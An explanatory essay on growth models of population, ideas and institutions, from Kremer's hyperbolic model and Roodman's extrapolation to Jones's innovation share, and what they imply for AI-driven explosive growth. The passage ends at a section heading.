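# Population, institutions and the Industrial Revolution in growth models, and what they imply for AI-driven growth

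## How growth models link population, ideas and institutions

Growth models are systems of equations that describe how an economy's output, technology and population change together over time. Much of this work aims to explain the Industrial Revolution, the shift to machine production that began in eighteenth-century Britain, and the rise in living standards that followed. One explanation is that more people find more ideas and better technology feeds more people, so the process speeds up. Other economists accept this link but add factors that affect how much a larger population yields, such as the pay of inventors, the number of children people have, or the schooling those children get. These factors depend partly on institutions, meaning the laws, organisations and customs that shape what people gain from their effort. Patent law, secure property and public schools are examples.

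How much population and institutions each contributed to past growth matters for forecasts about AI, because AI could multiply the number of workers, including researchers, without changing institutions. If population alone drove past growth, the added workers might be enough to speed growth up enormously, but they might have far less effect if institutions determined the rate of growth.

### The facts to be explained

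For most of history average income hardly moved. The economist Oded Galor finds that the living conditions of a fifteenth-century English farmer were much like those of a shepherd in Jericho at the dawn of agriculture (Galor (2024), in *Unified Growth Theory*). Between 1820 and 2020, however, average world output per person rose by 1,271%, or nearly fourteenfold, according to the Groningen Growth and Development Centre's *The Maddison Project* (2024). That increase works out at about 1.3% a year. The same database also shows pockets of growth before 1820. The exact size of the increase depends on how one compares prices between countries, which Bolt and van Zanden (2025) examine in *Maddison‐style estimates of the evolution of the world economy*.

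Galor puts world population at about 2.4 million in 10,000 BCE, 188 million in the year 1, 295 million in 1000, nearly half a billion in 1500 and nearly a billion around 1800. These totals imply that population grew by less than 0.05% a year until 1000, about 0.1% a year over the next five centuries and about 0.2% a year from 1500 to 1800. Growth peaked at over 2% in 1963, according to United Nations data reported in *Global population growth peaked six decades ago* (Ortiz-Ospina, 2026). By October 2025 it had fallen to 0.8%, with a population of 8.25 billion (DataReportal, *Digital 2026*, 2025). United Nations demographers expect population to peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and then decline slightly (Foxen, *Growing or shrinking?*, 2024).

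A full explanation has to cover three periods. For millennia, population grew but income per person did not. During industrialization, both rose together. Since the 1960s, the population growth rate has more than halved while income per person has kept rising.

### Why one idea can serve everyone

Any number of people can use an idea at once, but a tool serves only one worker at a time. Economists call ideas nonrival goods, and tools, land and hours of labour rival goods. Paul Romer built his 1990 theory of growth on this distinction. In *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (2021), Charles Jones gives the example of an employer who needs a million computers to equip a million workers, though somebody has to write the spreadsheet program only once.

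Returns to scale are therefore increasing. *Paul Romer* (Jones 2019), an earlier review of Romer's work, illustrates the argument with an antibiotic. A firm can double its output of the drug by building a second laboratory with identical equipment, chemists and ingredients, so there are constant returns to these rival inputs. Nobody has to rediscover the drug, because both laboratories use the same formula. If the firm doubles both the rival inputs and its stock of useful knowledge, output more than doubles.

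A country with twice the people needs twice as many computers to keep each worker equally well equipped, but all its workers can use the same ideas. Income per person therefore depends on the total stock of ideas, and a larger population can build a larger stock. The scale effect is the gain in new ideas, and so in technology, from having more people.

However, patents can restrict the use of an idea, and societies can forget one, as happened with Roman concrete. Jones also warns against applying the argument to single countries, because ideas cross borders. Luxembourg and Singapore, for example, rely on foreign inventions as well as their own. The relevant population is everyone in the places that exchange ideas, which is hard to determine for earlier centuries.

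### The idea production function

Models need a rule that converts researchers into ideas. The usual one is the idea production function:

new ideas per year = δ × R^λ × A^φ

Here R is the number of researchers, A is the stock of ideas, and δ is a constant that sets the productivity of research. The duplication parameter λ is the percentage rise in the yearly flow of new ideas when the number of researchers rises by 1%. It falls below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work. With λ = 3/4, doubling the number of researchers multiplies the flow by 2^(3/4), or about 1.68. Doubling the flow would take about 2.5 times as many researchers.

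The spillover parameter φ describes how past ideas affect the search for new ones. If φ is positive, old ideas help, as calculus helps an engineer. If φ is negative, earlier researchers have made the easy discoveries, so each new one takes more effort. At φ = 0 the two forces cancel, and a fixed number of researchers adds the same number of ideas every year. The percentage growth rate still falls, because ten new ideas a year are a 10% gain on a stock of 100 but only a 5% gain on a stock of 200. A fixed number of researchers sustains a constant growth rate only if φ = 1, as in Romer's 1990 model.

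The evidence points to φ below 1. Jones, Nicholas Bloom, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb compared research effort with productivity growth. In the United States since the 1930s, the number of researchers, adjusted for what it costs to employ them, has grown many times over, while productivity growth has held steady or declined. If λ = 1, these data imply φ of about −2. Data on computer chips imply a higher φ, about 0.8. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years from 1971, but by the end of the period each doubling took 18 times the research effort of the early 1970s.

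These two estimates disagree on whether past ideas make new ones easier or harder to find, and the first depends on the assumed λ. With λ = 3/4, the same American data would give φ of about −1.25. The data give a firmer estimate of the ratio λ/(1 − φ), which is about one third for either value of λ, and long-run growth depends on this ratio.

### The Malthusian economy

Incomes did not rise along with population from the start, although the scale effect by itself suggests they should have. The standard explanation goes back to the English economist Thomas Malthus, writing in 1798. In a Malthusian economy, better technology raises population instead of income per person. This happens if people have more surviving children when they are richer and if land is fixed, so that each additional worker adds less to output than the one before.

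In *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*, Ashraf and Galor (2011) use a compact model in which output is (A × X)^α × L^(1−α), where A is technology, X is land and L is the number of workers. The exponent α corresponds to the fixed-factor share, the part of output earned by inputs that do not grow as output grows. Output per worker is then (A × X / L)^α. Parents spend a constant fraction of their income on children, so the number of surviving children rises in proportion to income.

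Suppose α is 1/2 and technology doubles. Income per worker rises by 41%, and parents raise 41% more children. The next generation is larger but shares the same land, so income falls to 19% above its old level, then to 9% above it, and so on. Eventually population has doubled and income is back at its old level, where each adult raises exactly one surviving child. After a plague such as the Black Death, survivors are richer for a time, but they have larger families, so population recovers and income falls back.

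Ashraf and Galor tested this on countries in the years 1, 1000 and 1500. They used the date a region took up farming as a proxy for its technology, since an early start gave it a long lead. To separate cause from effect, they used the number of domesticable wild plant and animal species native to each region, which no society chose. Better technology and more productive land were associated with denser populations in all three years. Their estimated effects on income per person were about a tenth as large as those on population density and not significantly different from zero. Income figures for such remote dates are reconstructions, so the study could have missed a modest effect on income, but the contrast with population is large.

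The model also shows why faster invention alone could not have produced modern living standards. If technology improves steadily, population ends up growing at the same rate, and income settles just high enough for parents to have the number of children that this growth requires. With technology growing at 0.05% a year and generations of 25 years, income would be about 1.3% higher than without progress. At 2% a year, it would be about 64% higher. Under the same rules, a fourteenfold income would mean about fourteen surviving children per adult, so births must have stopped rising with income at some point.

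### Semi-endogenous and unified growth models

Economists have dealt with this change in birth rates in two ways. One is the semi-endogenous growth model, which takes population growth as given and works out its effect on technology. "Endogenous" means determined inside the model. The model is only "semi" endogenous because researchers produce technology inside it, but growth in the number of researchers comes from outside.

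The main result takes one step from the idea production function. The stock of ideas grows at the rate δ × R^λ / A^(1−φ). For this rate to stay constant, the top and the bottom of the fraction must grow equally fast, which gives:

long-run growth of ideas = λ × (growth of the number of researchers) / (1 − φ)

If researchers are a constant share of the population, their number grows as fast as the population does. With the ratio of one third found above and population growth of 1% a year, technology grows by about 0.33% a year in the long run. Doubling the number of researchers once would eventually raise the stock of ideas about 26% above its previous path, after which growth would return to its old rate. Long-run growth therefore depends on how fast the number of researchers rises, not on its size.

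Income per person in the United States has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, far above the 0.33% rate. Jones does not think this refutes the model, because by his accounting population growth contributed only around 20% of American growth since 1950. The rest came from more schooling, a better match of people to jobs, and a rising share of the world's workers in research. None of these can continue forever. The share of people doing research, for example, cannot pass 100%. But even in a model where population growth is the only permanent source of growth, other factors can dominate for generations.

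A unified growth model covers, in a single system, the path from Malthusian stagnation through the take-off (the start of sustained growth in income per person) and the fall in fertility to modern growth. It determines population together with technology and income. Galor, who introduced the term, objects that older theories start with societies already "parachuted" into modern growth and so cannot explain how they got there. He also rejects the idea that the Industrial Revolution was a sudden shock from outside, because productivity rose only gradually in its early decades. In Galor's account, population and technology slowly reinforced each other for thousands of years, until technology was changing fast enough to make education worthwhile and stagnation was no longer stable. This wider scope requires assumptions about how parents choose the number and schooling of their children, while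 a semi-endogenous model can take birth rates from the statistics.

### What can limit the yield of a larger population

A larger population finds more ideas only if some of its members look for them, and inventors need to be paid. Nonrivalry makes it hard to pay them. If firms pay every worker, machine and plot of land what it adds to output, these payments use up all of the output and leave nothing for the inventor. Jones concludes that perfect competition cannot support the best rate of invention and that some departure from it is needed, such as patent-protected profits. Two societies of equal size may therefore have very different numbers of researchers. Jones's model of industrialization captures this difference with the innovation share, which is the share of output paid to inventors.

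High and low fertility can both limit income growth. In a Malthusian economy, high birth rates turn each technical gain into a larger population, so a fall in births lets incomes rise. In unified growth models, such a fall helps explain how incomes escaped the Malthusian trap. After that escape, low fertility slows growth in the number of researchers, which semi-endogenous models imply will eventually slow income growth. Women now have 2.3 children on average, down from 3.3 in 1990, according to the International Institute for Sustainable Development's *Global population to peak this century*, which summarizes United Nations figures.

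Education determines how much each person can contribute. Jones attributes about a quarter of recent American growth to it but doubts that it could replace population growth. If a year of schooling raises a researcher's productivity by 5%, then twenty years of schooling multiply every researcher's productivity by a fixed amount, and the gain stops once everyone has twenty years. For education to drive growth permanently, children whose parents had twice the skills would have to learn twice as much per hour in school, and Jones sees essentially no evidence of that.

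Institutions most directly affect how much inventors earn. They also affect births and schooling, but so does technology, which makes the effects of population and institutions harder to separate. Galor treats institutions mainly as an influence on timing. In his account, societies that protected property rights, spread knowledge and traded more made the transition to sustained growth sooner, so weak institutions would delay it. The argument about inventors' pay allows a stronger conclusion, that a society paying its inventors too little might never take off, however many people it has.

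## Kremer's model: population alone drives technology

Michael Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993) presents one of the simplest models in which population and technology drive each other. Kremer assumed that each person has the same chance of inventing something, however many other people are alive. Twice as many people then produce twice as many inventions, which everybody can use. The model contains no patents, property rights or schools. Kremer accepted that institutions affect how inventive people are, but treated these differences as fluctuations that average out over thousands of years.

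### From technology to people and back

Output in the model is A × L^β × X^(1−β), where A is technology, L is population and X is a fixed amount of land. The exponent 1−β is land's share of output. With income held at subsistence, the level at which births and deaths balance, population is proportional to A^(1/(1−β)). If land earns a third of output, this exponent is 3, so doubling technology lets the same land support eight times as many people. (In Ashraf and Galor's model, doubling technology only doubles population, because technology there improves land alone.)

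Kremer then sets the growth rate of technology equal to δ × L. This is the idea production function with λ = 1, φ = 1 and the whole population as potential inventors. Population grows 1/(1−β) times as fast as technology, which gives his main result:

population growth rate = δ × L / (1−β)

A world of 200 million people therefore grows at twice the rate of a world of 100 million. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, whereas under exponential growth every doubling takes the same time. If the first takes 1,000 years, the next takes 500, then 250, and infinitely many doublings fit into 2,000 years, so population in the model reaches infinity at a finite date. Economists call this hyperbolic growth.

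### What decides whether growth explodes, and when

Other values of λ and φ can give very different results. Let σ be the percentage rise in output when the stock of ideas rises by 1%. Population at subsistence is then proportional to A^(σ/(1−β)). If a constant share of people look for ideas, the idea production function makes the yearly flow of new ideas proportional to A^(λσ/(1−β)) × A^φ. Dividing by A gives the growth rate:

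growth rate of ideas = m × A^k, with k = λσ/(1−β) − (1−φ)

The multiplier m combines everything that does not change with A, including research productivity δ, the share of people looking for ideas and the subsistence income. The first term in the exponent k measures how strongly better technology speeds up further progress by increasing the population. The second measures how much harder it becomes to sustain a given percentage growth rate as ideas accumulate.

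If k is positive, each advance speeds up the next, and the stock of ideas reaches infinity after this many years, where A₀ is the present stock:

1 / (k × m × A₀^k)

The present growth rate of ideas is m × A₀^k, and the wait is 1 divided by the product of k and that rate. With k = 3 and ideas growing at 0.02% a year, the wait is about 1,670 years. Doubling m halves it, and cutting m to a tenth lengthens it to almost 17,000 years. If k is zero, growth continues at the constant rate m. If k is negative, the growth rate falls toward zero however large m is.

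Institutions that pay inventors better, or move more people into research, raise m. Institutions can therefore shift the date of an explosion by millennia, but whether one happens depends on the exponent k. This assumes that m does not change systematically with population. If larger societies also tended to develop better institutions, part of the acceleration that Kremer attributes to the number of people would be due to institutions.

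When φ is below 1, k is positive only if λ/(1−φ) is larger than land's share divided by σ. Kremer set σ at 1 and estimated λ and φ from two facts. The first is that population growth had historically risen roughly in proportion to population. The second is that modern technology was growing at about 2% a year while population in the leading economies grew at 1%. The second fact implies that λ/(1−φ) is 2, and the two together give λ = 1.2 and φ = 0.4.

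In Kremer's calculation, all modern productivity growth comes from population growth, whereas Jones attributes only about a fifth of American growth to population. The later American data imply a ratio of about one third, the land share Kremer assumed, so k falls to zero. But Kremer called one third a generous estimate. He used one tenth as an example for a model that includes capital as an accumulable input, and at that value k is positive again.

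| Assumptions (σ = 1) | λ | φ | Land's share | k | Effect of doubling population on its growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kremer's simple model | 1 | 1 | 1/3 | 3 | doubles |
| Each inventor adds a fixed amount to A | 1 | 0 | 1/3 | 2 | rises 59% |
| Kremer's fit to past and modern growth | 1.2 | 0.4 | 1/3 | 3 | doubles |
| American research data | 1 | −2 | 1/3 | 0 | none |
| American research data, smaller land share | 1 | −2 | 1/10 | 7 | rises 62% |

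The modern evidence therefore does not settle whether the past feedback was explosive. It would have been explosive if the land share was small, but borderline if the share was a third.

### Why the model does not reach infinity

Kremer did not expect population to become infinite. In his fuller model, population takes time to respond to income, so income has to rise gradually for population to keep pace as technology speeds up. Based on evidence on births, he assumed that population growth rises with income in poor societies and falls with it in rich ones. Above a certain income, population can no longer keep up with technology, so income rises quickly and births fall. If φ is below 1, growth eventually settles at a rate that depends on population growth, as in a semi-endogenous model.

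The model thus assumes that births fall without explaining why parents choose fewer children, but it does explain why growth could stop accelerating. Davidson (2021), in *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, dates the change to around 1880, when people in richer countries began to have fewer children even as they grew wealthier. After that, new ideas raised incomes instead of population, and growth in the leading economies has stayed roughly constant since 1900.

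### Population growth since one million B.C.

Kremer's first test used estimates of world population for 37 periods, from 125,000 people in one million B.C. to 5.3 billion in 1990. Population grew less than 0.00073% a year between 200,000 and 10,000 B.C., 0.037% a year from then until the year 1, and 0.073% a year from the year 1 to 1600.

Kremer regressed the population growth rate in each period on population at the start of that period. Each additional billion people was associated with annual growth about 0.52 percentage points higher, with a standard error of 0.03. Population size accounted for 92% of the variation in growth rates, and the fitted line passed almost exactly through zero, as the model requires. When Kremer estimated the exponent on population, the estimates ranged from 0.9 to 1.4, where 1 means exact proportionality. Results were similar using only the data after 200 B.C.

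Many quantities that accelerate over time would correlate with population, so Kremer considered a rival model in which technological growth accelerates without any effect from population. To match the historical record, φ would have to be about 4. The doubling of technology after the Second World War would then have raised its growth rate eightfold, which did not happen.

The regression gives weaker evidence on whether the Industrial Revolution was part of the trend. Kremer found no break at 1800 in the full sample, but he could find one if he ended the data in 1960. He suggested that research productivity per person (m), which his regression assumes is constant, might have risen around 1800 for social or technological reasons. The regression also omits the innovation share, which *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?* (Jones 1999) adds to the explanation.

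### Regions that lost contact after the ice age

The second test compares separate regions instead of tracking population over time. Around 10,000 B.C. melting ice raised the seas, flooded land bridges and ended nearly all contact between the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island, a small island near Tasmania. If these regions began with similar technology and population density, the larger ones had more inventors and, according to the model, should have advanced faster.

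By 1500 the regions' levels of technology ranked as the model predicted. The Old World led, followed by the Americas, which had cities, farming and calendars, and then Australia, whose people lived by hunting and gathering. Tasmania came next. Its people lacked the boomerang and the spear-thrower, and had lost the ability to make bone tools. The last people on Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea isolated them. Kremer calculated that if technology did not depend on initial population, the four regions still inhabited would fall into this order by chance one time in 24. Including Flinders Island lowers the probability to one in 120.

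He also predicted population densities, choosing the growth constant so that the model matched the Old World.

| Region | Land (million km²) | People per km², about 1500 | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84.0 | 4.85 | 4.85 (by construction) |
| Americas | 38.4 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |

The prediction for the Americas is less than a sixth of the estimated density. The constant that fits the Old World is also more than six times the constant from the population regression. Kremer showed that part of the gap could come from bad data. If 10 million people were alive in 10,000 B.C. instead of 4 million, and sub-Saharan Africa counted as a separate region, the prediction for the Americas would rise to about 0.2.

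The five regions rank as the model predicts, which is suggestive evidence for the scale effect, and the loss of tools in Tasmania fits the idea that small groups struggle to sustain technology. However, large continents had more inventors than islands and probably also more species worth domesticating, the variable Ashraf and Galor used to predict early farming. Records from a single country such as England can better separate the effect of population from that of geography.

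### Roodman's extrapolation

In 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbolic curve to world population since the year 1 and, apparently as a joke, forecast infinite population on Friday 13 November 2026. By late 2025 population growth had slowed to 0.8% a year, whereas Kremer's regression line would imply over 4%.

Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, applied the approach to gross world product, the total output of the world economy, which he considered a better indicator of the capacity to innovate than population. His series runs from $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE, or 4 million people living on $400 a year each, to $73.6 trillion in 2019, all in 1990 dollars. In his model, the growth rate depends on output raised to a power, which he estimated at about 0.55, and on random shocks whose effects carry forward. Because of these shocks, some simulated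 histories starting in 10,000 BCE exploded by 3000 BCE, while others had not by 5000 CE.

Roodman's model, projected forward from 2019, gave a median date of 2047 for infinite output, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. The forum post *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* reports that the model gave a 50% probability of explosive growth (30% a year or more) by 2043.

Roodman did not expect infinite output, since inventions take time to spread and production uses up natural resources. When he added a resource that the economy depletes, the simulated explosion turned into a collapse. He took this as a sign that the world economy is unstable over the long run, and he thought AI was the most likely cause of another acceleration.

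With a power of 0.55, and ignoring shocks, the forecast of an explosion in 28 years requires growth of about 6.5% in its starting year, 2019, roughly twice the actual rate. World output then shrank in the pandemic year of 2020, rebounded in 2021 and grew by about 3% a year from 2022 to 2024. With the same power but 3% starting growth, the explosion moves to around 2080. Even that date assumes that growth will start accelerating again, which it has not done for decades.

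### One curve or several jumps

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel doubts that there was a long acceleration in growth to extrapolate. He first objects to the data. As far as he could establish, Kremer's population figures for 10,000 to 400 B.C. derive from a single speculative paragraph in an older book. Kremer's own appendix shows how uncertain such figures are, since one source gives 86.5 million people in 4000 B.C. and his main source gives 7 million.

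Kremer argued that random errors would work against his hypothesis. If a population estimate is too low, growth in the next period looks too fast, which makes small populations appear to grow quickly. His argument does not cover errors that the compilers' assumptions introduced. The output series do not provide an independent check either. Hanson (2000), in *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes*, uses a series built partly on the same population figures as Kremer's, and Roodman's series starts from the same figure of 4 million people.

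Garfinkel also ran a regression like Kremer's on the data up to 1700. The exponent on population came out between about −0.2 and 0.5, a range that includes zero, which would mean plain exponential growth. He thinks it at least as plausible that the pattern of growth changed a few times, most recently around the Industrial Revolution. Industrialization began in Britain, although China had roughly thirty times as many people. Modern growth rates also differ widely between countries for reasons other than size, as North and South Korea show.

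Kremer's model concerns everyone who exchanges ideas and does not predict which country will lead. The British case therefore counts less against the model than it first appears to, but the model cannot explain why Britain came first. Kremer wrote that institutions are critical to explaining differences between countries and changes over shorter periods.

In the discussion below Garfinkel's essay, Roodman replied that the growth rate need not be proportional to size for the curve to reach infinity. It only has to rise with some positive power of size. The AI researcher Paul Christiano agreed that the figures for the years 1 to 1500 are too unreliable to use. He still preferred a model of continuous acceleration with random shocks, arguing that it needs fewer assumptions than several separate growth rates and fits the better data after 1500. Garfinkel answered that a transition lasting a few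 centuries would look much the same after 1500.

Roodman's own tests give Garfinkel some support. When he fitted his model to output up to 1700, only about 5% of simulated paths reached the actual output of 1820. Output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the model's 90th percentile, even after he added the earlier data. He conceded that growth may have accelerated in episodes. The population figures are so uncertain that both accounts fit them.

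Growth could accelerate again even if it rose in separate jumps in the past. Hanson treated economic history as a series of steady growth rates and calculated that if the next jump resembled earlier ones, the world economy could within a century be doubling every two weeks or faster. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* argues on this basis that explosive growth would still be plausible without a smooth trend, though the case for it would be somewhat weaker. Garfinkel agrees that counting past jumps alone would put the odds of at least one more above 50%, but he gives such reasoning little weight.

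Two or three jumps are weak evidence for predicting the size or date of the next. The cause of the past acceleration also matters. If it was a growing number of inventors, AI systems that invent could restart the acceleration. If it was a single change, such as the shift from farming to production that needs little land, the past gives less reason to expect AI to speed up growth, as Davidson notes.

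## Jones's model: the share of output paid to inventors

Kremer assumed that institutions vary independently of population, so their effects average out over thousands of years. Jones kept the feedback between people and technology but let one institution change over time, the share of output paid to inventors, which he called the innovation share, π. In a 1999 working paper, published in a journal in 2001, he simulated the world economy from 25,000 B.C. onwards and worked out how much of the growth in new ideas came from a larger population and how much from a larger π.

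### Output, ideas and the pay of inventors

Goods in the model come from ideas, labour and a fixed amount of land:

output = ε × A^σ × L_Y^β × X^(1−β)

L_Y is the number of people making goods, and the exponents have the same meaning as in Kremer's model. The new term ε equals 1 in normal times and drops below 1 during wars, epidemics and famines. All other workers look for ideas. If there are L_A of them, they find δ × L_A^λ × A^φ new ideas per period.

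The model assumes for simplicity that nobody owns the land, so all output goes to workers. Inventors receive a share π, the innovation share, and goods makers receive the rest. This share determines how many people do each job, because people switch between jobs until both pay the same wage. Suppose 100 people produce output worth 1,000 and π is 5%. Inventors share 50 and goods makers share 950, so wages are equal only if there are 5 inventors and 95 goods makers, each earning 10. With equal wages, π is also the share of labour spent looking for ideas.

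Jones interprets π as the combined effect of everything that lets inventors profit from their work, including royal patronage, prizes and patents. He also includes property rights in general, because a patent is worth only what its owner can earn by selling the product. The equations do not represent courts or patent offices separately.

Since L_A equals π times the labour force L, the yearly flow of ideas is δ × π^λ × L^λ × A^φ. Doubling either π or L therefore raises the flow of ideas by the same proportion, which is 68% if λ is 3/4. However, π cannot exceed 100%, and additional people have to live off the same land.

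### How births and deaths respond to income

Kremer assumed that births fall once people are rich enough, while Jones derived the fall from parents' choices. Each person in the model divides their time between work and raising children. A higher wage lets people earn their subsistence in fewer hours, which frees time for children. It also makes them richer, so they want more of everything, including children. But an hour spent with a child now costs more in lost pay, which discourages births. Jones chose preferences under which the effect of lost pay outweighs the effect of higher income, so births increase with wages only while people are so poor that earning subsistence takes up much of their day.

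The death rate falls steadily as income rises. About 5% of people die each year at an income of $250 (in 1990 dollars), about 1% at $5,000, and everyone dies if income falls to $50. With the model's birth and death rates, population is constant when income is about $250 per person, grows fastest (about 1.8% a year) at a few thousand dollars, and stops growing near $50,000.

These curves rest on little data. Jones fitted birth rates to six observations of income and population growth, three of which he called rough guesses. He also assumed that birth and death rates approach zero at very high incomes. Population growth therefore eventually ends, and income growth then slows toward zero, although income keeps rising without limit.

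### The condition for a take-off

More people find more ideas, which raises output per worker, but they also crowd the land, which lowers it. Whether income per person ever takes off depends on which effect is stronger. Jones measures the difference with θ:

θ = λσ/(1−φ) − (1−β)

The first term is the percentage by which a 1% larger population eventually raises output per worker through ideas, and the second is the percentage by which it lowers output per worker through crowding. Jones used λ = 3/4, σ = 1, φ = 1/2 and β = 2/3, which gives θ = 1.5 − 0.33, or about 1.17. At these values, doubling the population eventually multiplies the stock of ideas by 2.8. Crowding alone would cut output per worker by 21%, so income per person ends up about 2.2 times as high.

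If θ is positive, as it is here, the feedback produces a take-off without any change in institutions. If θ is zero or negative, technology and population can still grow forever, but income per person does not. Paying inventors a larger share of output would then raise income per person only until population caught up, so in the model good institutions cannot make up for a scale effect that is too weak.

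θ is positive in exactly the cases in which k, the exponent in the growth equation derived from Kremer's model, is positive. With the American research data from Jones's later review, θ, like k, is zero if land earns a third of output, and no industrial revolution occurs. With a land share of one tenth, θ is about 0.23, which is enough for a take-off but a much weaker one. The inevitability that Jones found in 1999 therefore depends on a larger scale effect than his later data support, at least if those data also describe the distant past.

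Jones first ran the model with π fixed at 0.5% and no disturbances, to check that the feedback could work alone. Income barely moved for thousands of years and then rose sharply around the time of the Industrial Revolution. But the simulated population was too large throughout history, so he let π and ε vary.

### How Jones inferred the innovation share

No records of inventors' earnings go back to 25,000 B.C., so Jones inferred π, the share of output paid to inventors, from population. For each of the 24 intervals between successive estimates of world population, he looked for the value of π that made simulated population growth match the data. In the model, a higher π leads to more ideas and higher income, which raises births and lowers deaths, so faster population growth implies a higher π. When population shrank or grew very slowly, even a π of zero produced too many people, so he set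 π to zero and lowered ε until the simulation matched the data.

Jones could estimate only the product δ × π^λ from population data, since highly productive research with few inventors can yield as many ideas as less productive research with many. He therefore also had to assume a value of π for the twentieth century. He chose 0.05, above the roughly 3% of output that advanced countries spend on research and development, because he reasoned that official statistics miss some of the effort that produces ideas. If he had chosen 0.03, almost every earlier value would have shrunk in proportion, and the comparison between periods would have barely changed.

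The innovation share in this model is therefore a residual, the part of idea growth that population and past ideas do not explain. Anything that made the average person more inventive raises it, including literacy, printing, scientific method and contact between distant regions. Errors in the population figures also change it. Jones discusses the result mainly as a history of property rights, but other interpretations are possible.

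The values for the last thousand years show why this matters.

| Period | Inferred π | Loss of productivity (from ε) |
|---|---|---|
| 1000–1100 | 0.71% | none |
| 1100–1200 | 0 | 18% |
| 1200–1300 | 0 | 29% |
| 1300–1400 | 0 | 32% |
| 1400–1500 | 0 | 5% |
| 1500–1600 | 0.44% | none |
| 1600–1700 | 0 | 23% |
| 1700–1800 | 0.88% | none |
| 1800–1900 | 0.40% | none |
| 1900–2000 | 5% (assumed) | none |

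Jones links the losses of productivity to the Mongol invasions, the Black Death, the Thirty Years' War and the Manchu conquest of China. The timing fits, but the method allows no new ideas between 1400 and 1500, the century of Gutenberg's printing press, or between 1600 and 1700, the century of Newton. The share paid to inventors, π, is also zero from 500 B.C. to A.D. 600. A π of zero in these periods means that population growth was too slow for the method to detect any invention, so it isn't evidence that inventors earned nothing.

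Between 5000 B.C. and the year 1, the inferred share averages about 0.26% and peaks at 0.47%, a level the simulated economy does not regularly exceed until recent times. Jones notes that writing, cities, ships and the widespread use of metals date from these millennia. He leaves open whether inventors in Mesopotamia or Egypt could keep more of what they earned.

Jones also relied on a judgement about history when he chose φ. With φ = 1, the calculation implied that inventors received about 5% of output around 5000 B.C., a share not reached again until the twentieth century. He found this implausible and chose φ = 1/2. His belief about early property rights therefore helped determine the model he used to infer their history.

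### How much each factor contributed

In the simulation, people around 25,000 B.C. found one new idea every few hundred years. An "idea" is a unit of productivity, and one unit raised output by about 0.15% at that time. In the twentieth century, people found about 110,000 times as many new ideas per year. Because the flow of ideas is a product, Jones could split the increase into three factors, shown here relative to the first period.

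| Period | From π | From population | From past ideas | New ideas per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000–10,000 B.C. | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10,000–5000 B.C. | 3.5 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 4 |
| 5000 B.C.–year 0 | 26.9 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 39 |
| 0–1000 | 6.9 | 19.1 | 2.0 | 267 |
| 1000–1500 | 16.9 | 26.7 | 2.3 | 1,027 |
| 1500–1900 | 38.8 | 38.2 | 2.6 | 3,834 |
| 1900–2000 | 244.7 | 107.8 | 4.2 | 110,467 |

Because the factors multiply, their contributions are easier to compare as doublings. The total increase is 16.8 doublings, of which π accounts for 7.9 (about 47%), population for 6.8 (40%) and past ideas for 2.1 (12%). π therefore contributed only somewhat more than population, although its factor of 245 is more than twice population's 108.

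Before 1900, population and π, the share of output paid to inventors, each contributed about 44% of the growth in the flow of ideas. π became the larger contributor only in the twentieth century, when the yearly flow of ideas was 29 times its 1500–1900 level. Measured in logarithms, π accounted for about 55% of that increase and population for 31%.

The table uses population and the stock of ideas at the start of each interval, so its last row describes 1900. The simulated economy produced about 63,000 ideas over the twentieth century, compared with 42 in the first 15,000 years. By these totals, the yearly rate rose about 225,000-fold, and the contribution of π is slightly lower, at 45%.

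The division also treats population as given, though in the model population responds to technology. Before incomes took off, a higher π mostly led to a larger population, so part of the 108 attributed to population is a delayed effect of earlier increases in π. Population doesn't affect π in the model, because π is set outside it. If larger societies developed better ways of rewarding inventors, some of the 245 attributed to π should be credited to population.

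### How far the split depends on λ and φ

Jones inferred the stock of ideas in each period from population, without using λ or φ. Changing these parameters therefore leaves the total increase at roughly 110,000-fold and changes only how much of it is attributed to population, past ideas and π. The first row below uses Jones's own values. In the other rows, π accounts for whatever population and past ideas do not explain.

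| Values | From π | From population | From past ideas | Share of π (logs) | Share of population (logs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 3/4, φ = 1/2 (Jones) | 245 | 108 | 4.2 | 47% | 40% |
| λ = 1, φ = 1/2 | 51 | 515 | 4.2 | 34% | 54% |
| λ = 1, φ = 1/8 | 150 | 515 | 1.4 | 43% | 54% |
| λ = 0.2, φ = 1/2 | 7,560 | 3.5 | 4.2 | 77% | 11% |
| λ = 1.2, φ = 0.4 (Kremer) | 20 | 1,790 | 3.1 | 26% | 64% |

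With φ at 1/2, population contributes more to the increase than π when λ is above about 0.82, which is only slightly higher than the 3/4 that Jones chose. He based that value on estimates of the social return to research and described it as reasonable but hard to pin down. The ranking of the two factors is therefore not robust. However, π contributes at least a quarter of the increase in every row, even with the values that Kremer estimated without using π.

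Some values of λ imply an implausibly small share for inventors in the earliest period. At Jones's values, the share is about 0.003%, equivalent to the working time of about 100 people in a world of 3.34 million. With λ = 1 and φ = 1/2, it is equivalent to about 3,300 people. With λ = 0.2, it is equivalent to far less than the working time of one person, which rules that value out. Even λ = 1/2 is ruled out for the same reason, so the plausible values of λ lie mostly in the range where π and population contribute similar amounts.

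Jones's later review uses American data, with λ = 1 and φ = −2. With these values, past ideas make new ones harder to find, so the larger stock of ideas in 1900 reduces the flow of new ideas about 300-fold. To offset this, π has to rise by a factor of about 66,000, and the share for the earliest period is equivalent to two or three people's working time. Such a low share is hard to believe, which suggests that ideas did not become harder to find at the modern rate throughout history.

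The October 1999 abstract of Jones's paper called the rise in the share of output paid to inventors "the single most important factor" in the transition to modern growth. By March 2000 Jones had softened the claim by adding "arguably", which he kept in the version published in 2001.

### The Industrial Revolution and the twentieth century

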